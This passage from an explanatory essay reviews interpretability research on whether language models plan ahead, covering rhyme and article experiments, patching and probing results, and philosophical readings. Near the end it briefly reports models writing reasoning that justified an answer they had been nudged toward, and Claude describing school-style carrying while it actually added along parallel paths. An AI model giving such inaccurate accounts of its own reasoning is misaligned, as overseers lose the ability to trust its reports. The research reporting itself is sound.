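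On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design and got a loss of 3.28 from ordinary training and 3.40 from myopic training. A version that could read only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a second family of models, Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although those models started from parameters that ordinary training had already set. Because all these models are tiny by current standards, the GPT-2 results are now mostly of historical interest, but the trend with size is still relevant.

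A model can have foresight without pre-caching. Foresight depends on whether a later word that the model represents affects what it writes now, not on whether the model computes information for the sake of later words. Representing "accountant" helps a model predict "an", the next word, so even myopic training would reward it. The representation would count as a breadcrumb, but it would still represent a later word and guide the present one. The model computes the sine only for later use, but the sine represents nothing about the future, so computing it is pre-caching without foresight.

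### A rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an article on the website Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. The model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

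The researchers trained a second network to break the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to go with a recognizable concept. At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them, and the "rabbit" and "habit" features in turn raised the probability of those words at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining information about the rhyme and the subject only when the last word was due.

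The features for a planned rhyme also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features strengthened other features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", dropping the comparison as well as the animal. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

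This is good evidence of foresight. The model represents a possible last word and writes "like" partly because of that representation. The "green" feature counts as representing a later word because it is active before "green" appears and helps cause the model to write it. The feature itself doesn't mark the word as lying in the future, since it is also active when "green" is already in the text.

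It is also some evidence of selection. Two candidate words were active together, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, rather like the two routes on the Sokoban board. A search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would need some criterion for judging which endings are better, and adding or suppressing words doesn't reveal one.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the features in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

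Another model rhymed the same line without showing signs of planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word altogether. No group of features met these conditions. The features promoting "habit" had an effect only immediately before that word. Among the other features involved, some responded to sounds like "et", and some to expressions of compulsion like "had to grab". "Habit" fits both, so the model could have chosen it just before writing it.

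The analysis covered features from only one type of component, so it may have missed a plan stored elsewhere. But it shows that a line that rhymes and makes sense does not prove that the model planned ahead.

The same model met the test on some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 tasks that its instruction-tuned version, which had extra training to follow requests, could solve. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. Features promoting the "1" that picks out this element were active before the model wrote a comma that comes earlier in the code. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

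One of their other cases is less convincing. The model was asked to compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), and the researchers trace its plan to write a "2" in the formula to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. That word appears to come before the words "tetrahedral number". If so, the model couldn't yet have been planning the formula, because it reads from left to right and hadn't reached the words that say which number to compute. Suppressing the feature did remove the "2", but perhaps because the feature carried more general information that later steps used. Passing both of their tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a planned word at the position where they found it.

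The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues infer that the model could already plan before instruction tuning, and that the tuning mostly improves how it chooses among plans.

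### "An" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets out two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

A model completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting this representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model would presumably write "is" whatever it had represented, so there would be no backward planning. Foresight about the wording requires backward planning, because the later word must affect what the model writes before it.

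Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences like the one about financial records. The smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and in those cases features for the coming noun were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected its choice of "a". That makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun mainly to choose "an".

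The middle-sized models often failed, but multiplying their noun features by five made "an" much more likely. Doing this to randomly chosen features didn't have that effect. These models had the beginnings of the mechanism, but it was too weak to overcome the default.

The "accountant" feature might instead raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, without the model computing which article fits the noun. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change too, so most of the original effect must pass through other features, such as those for choosing between "a" and "an".

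Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and so have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a different task, in which the model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct verb is "is", because one dog remains, and the model probably doesn't store "is 1 dog" as a unit. Some smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Like the chess network that finds a sacrifice but plays a quiet move, they had the relevant information, but it didn't determine their output.

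The foresight in the "accountant" case covers a distance of one word. It is still foresight, for the same reason that the missile's is.

### Rhyming by looking back

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning over longer distances. They used 985 opening lines written by another model, so that the models they tested couldn't complete memorized poems. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it seems to write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound it needs.

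The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Other words in the second line changed too, but the changes didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and kept steering the model towards the new sound, the model was no more likely to produce it from the altered line than from the original one. The models therefore showed forward planning but little backward planning, except in short phrases. For example, features for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night".

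Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models store the rhyme in a couplet. They trained simple probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the line break, in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes worked well, especially on larger models. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average. On ordinary prose, similar probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies once the word was eight tokens ahead. So the models hold more information about a distant word when the form of the text constrains it.

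Patching gave a very different result. Ma and Rui took pairs of opening lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", copied activations from the model's run on one line into its run on the other, and counted how often the second line of the couplet then ended on the new rhyme. The table shows the results of patching every layer at once.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
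|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used information held at the line break to choose its rhyme. Patching the single most effective layer there redirected 63% of the rhymes (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the researchers used only five pairs of lines, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A second method, with far more data, gave rates of 85% to 95% in the same model and rates near zero at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

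This is a particularly clear example of look-ahead that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. A model that doesn't use the line break could still have a plan, stored at the last word instead. Nor does using the line break show that a model is planning. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads copy rhyme information from the last word to the line break, where the model later reads it, but this information could just be the sound of a word that has already appeared. It would count as foresight only if it affected the words leading up to the rhyme, and the patching results cover only the rhyme itself.

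Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, did test those words, and their conclusion was more favorable to planning. They averaged a model's activations over many opening lines that ended in the same rhyme sound, and repeated this for ten sounds. They then added the difference between two of these averages at the end of a new line, to push the model from one sound to the other. This changed the rhymes of all 23 models they tried, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Pushing at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with what Ma and Rui found for Gemma3 27B.

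Next, Maar and colleagues took the second lines that the models had written, removed the opening line and the last word, and asked for a new last word. For example, they cut "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In all the models, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. When the researchers had pushed a model towards a different rhyme as it wrote the line, the new word fit that rhyme about as often as new words for ordinary lines fit theirs. The models must therefore have prepared for the rhyme to some extent in the words before it. They also switched between "a" and "an" when the researchers pushed them towards a different noun. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

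Maar and colleagues probably disagree with Hanna and Ameisen partly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the opening line in place and kept steering the model while it chose the last word. Either of these could produce a rhyme even if the rest of the line prepared for it poorly. Maar and colleagues removed the opening line and did not steer the model during the last word, which better tests whether the line suits its ending. They also shifted the whole average pattern of activations, while Hanna and Ameisen changed only features selected by an automatic rule, which missed many.

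The two findings may also differ less than they seem to. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried between 59% and 93% of the effect in four examples. The heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line. A line will pass their test if the rhyme influences the last few words before it, even if the ending was still open when the line began. "Universal" seems right for this modest kind of preparation, but the kind in Claude's couplet, where a word chosen at the line break shaped the sentence, hasn't been shown to be universal.

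Even the modest kind has two possible explanations. A model might write "sun and" because it represents "rain" as the next noun. Or it might have learned that certain phrases tend to follow a line ending in "pain", without representing any word that hasn't appeared. Pushing the model from one rhyme sound to another would change the phrase under either explanation. The rabbit experiment is stronger evidence because it switched between two words with the same rhyme, so the change in the sentence can't have come from the sound alone.

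### Predicting people who planned

People plan words and sometimes whole sentences ahead as they speak and write, and Wu and colleagues cite decades of research on this. The text that language models train on reflects this planning. A poet who wants to end a line on "rabbit" may write "like a starving" to get there. A model trained on that line learns to predict "like", which the poet chose because of a later word. The poet's role is like that of the search program behind Leela's training data.

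If a model repeats a couplet it has memorized, the poet's foresight is enough to explain the rhyme, just as the programmers' wit explains the puns of Block's conversation machine. A new couplet needs a further explanation, because no poet planned it.

Perhaps predicting a planner requires planning. If an author wrote "an" because "accountant" was coming, then a model that predicts "an" might seem to need the noun too. Its chance of being right depends on the nouns that could follow:

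P(an) = Σ_w P(w) · v(w)

Here w ranges over the possible nouns, P(w) is the probability that the author will use w, and v(w) is 1 if the noun takes "an" and 0 if it takes "a". If the model gives "accountant" 0.6, "auditor" 0.1 and "bookkeeper" 0.3, the probability of "an" is 0.7. Only this total affects the loss on this word, so a model that had learned to give "an" a probability of 0.7 whenever the text was about financial records would do equally well without representing any noun.

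A model doesn't strictly need to plan in order to predict a planner, but planning may be an efficient way to do it. A model that has learned which noun fits a description and which article each noun takes can combine the two to predict the article for a description it has never seen. The noun then plays the same role as Whiten's single internal state, which replaces a long list of links between cues and responses.

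Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after simpler ways of reducing the loss have run out, because planning is demanding. They also discuss a suggestion that ordinary training weakens the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. Training a model on text it writes itself would expose it to the results of its earlier choices, which might encourage more planning.

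Predicting an author's sentence also differs from writing one. In training, representing "accountant" amounts to predicting what someone else wrote, and the prediction can't change the text. When people use the model, its predictions determine what it writes, so the same representation makes the model more likely to write "accountant". The computation is the same in both cases, but it guides what the model does only in the second. Even then, a model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet Butlin's condition for agency, although it may represent a later word and write towards it.

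A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do much of this work in text. It can propose an option, work out where it leads, reject it and try another, with each step available to later computations. This lets it compare many more options than would fit into the computation for a single token. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. After this training, a comparison that used to take a page may take a line or happen within the model's activations, so work once done at run time becomes part of an amortized policy. Training can also teach a model to compare options at greater length, which increases the work done at run time. The written steps aren't always what produced the answer, though. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models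 often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases, the answer probably guided the reasoning, and the planning took place before the first written step.

### What philosophers make of the mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can learn little about how a model performs a task from the task it was trained on. A model might predict the next token from counts of which words follow which, or by forming concepts. They think that studies of internal mechanisms support the second possibility, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the many ways one thing can appear, as when a single feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts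 and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorized facts with a procedure that connects them.

One of their main examples is "grokking". A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly does well on new ones too, often while its internal complexity falls. This suggests it has found a simpler rule and no longer needs the memorized answers. Grokking is a good reason to doubt the view that a trained network must be a compressed version of Block's machine. Beckmann and Queloz say Millière and Buckner have discussed this view without endorsing it.

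Beckmann and Queloz also hold that a model learns a distinction only if it helps predict the next token. Wu and colleagues' sine task shows that this claim needs a small amendment, since the distinction can help predict a later token instead and may usually not help at all.

They don't think these forms of understanding are much like ours, because of what they call parallel mechanisms. The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers seems to be an example. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and finding the last digit along another, then combining the two to get 95. When asked how it did this, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

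The evidence on planning is similarly uneven. Nainani and colleagues found both planning and improvisation in one model, even from one token to the next. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common tasks that reduce the loss most. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme contribute little to answering questions. This evidence supports Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion that finding out how language models work is more useful than asking whether they understand, yes or no. Asking whether a model plans is also too coarse, since the answer can differ between choosing an article and choosing a rhyme.

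In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) defend the use of interventions on language models by comparing them with interventions in neuroscience, while acknowledging that evolved brains and engineered networks differ greatly. They argue that researchers in both fields can aim to explain a capacity by linking it to particular components and patterns of activity, which they can't do by observing only inputs and outputs. The rhyme studies support this, because Gemma-2-2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both found a rhyme for "grab it", and researchers could distinguish the two models only by intervening.

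A model can have a concept without having foresight. For example, a model whose "rabbit" feature responds to rabbits in every language may understand the word in Beckmann and Queloz's first sense and still write every couplet without planning ahead.
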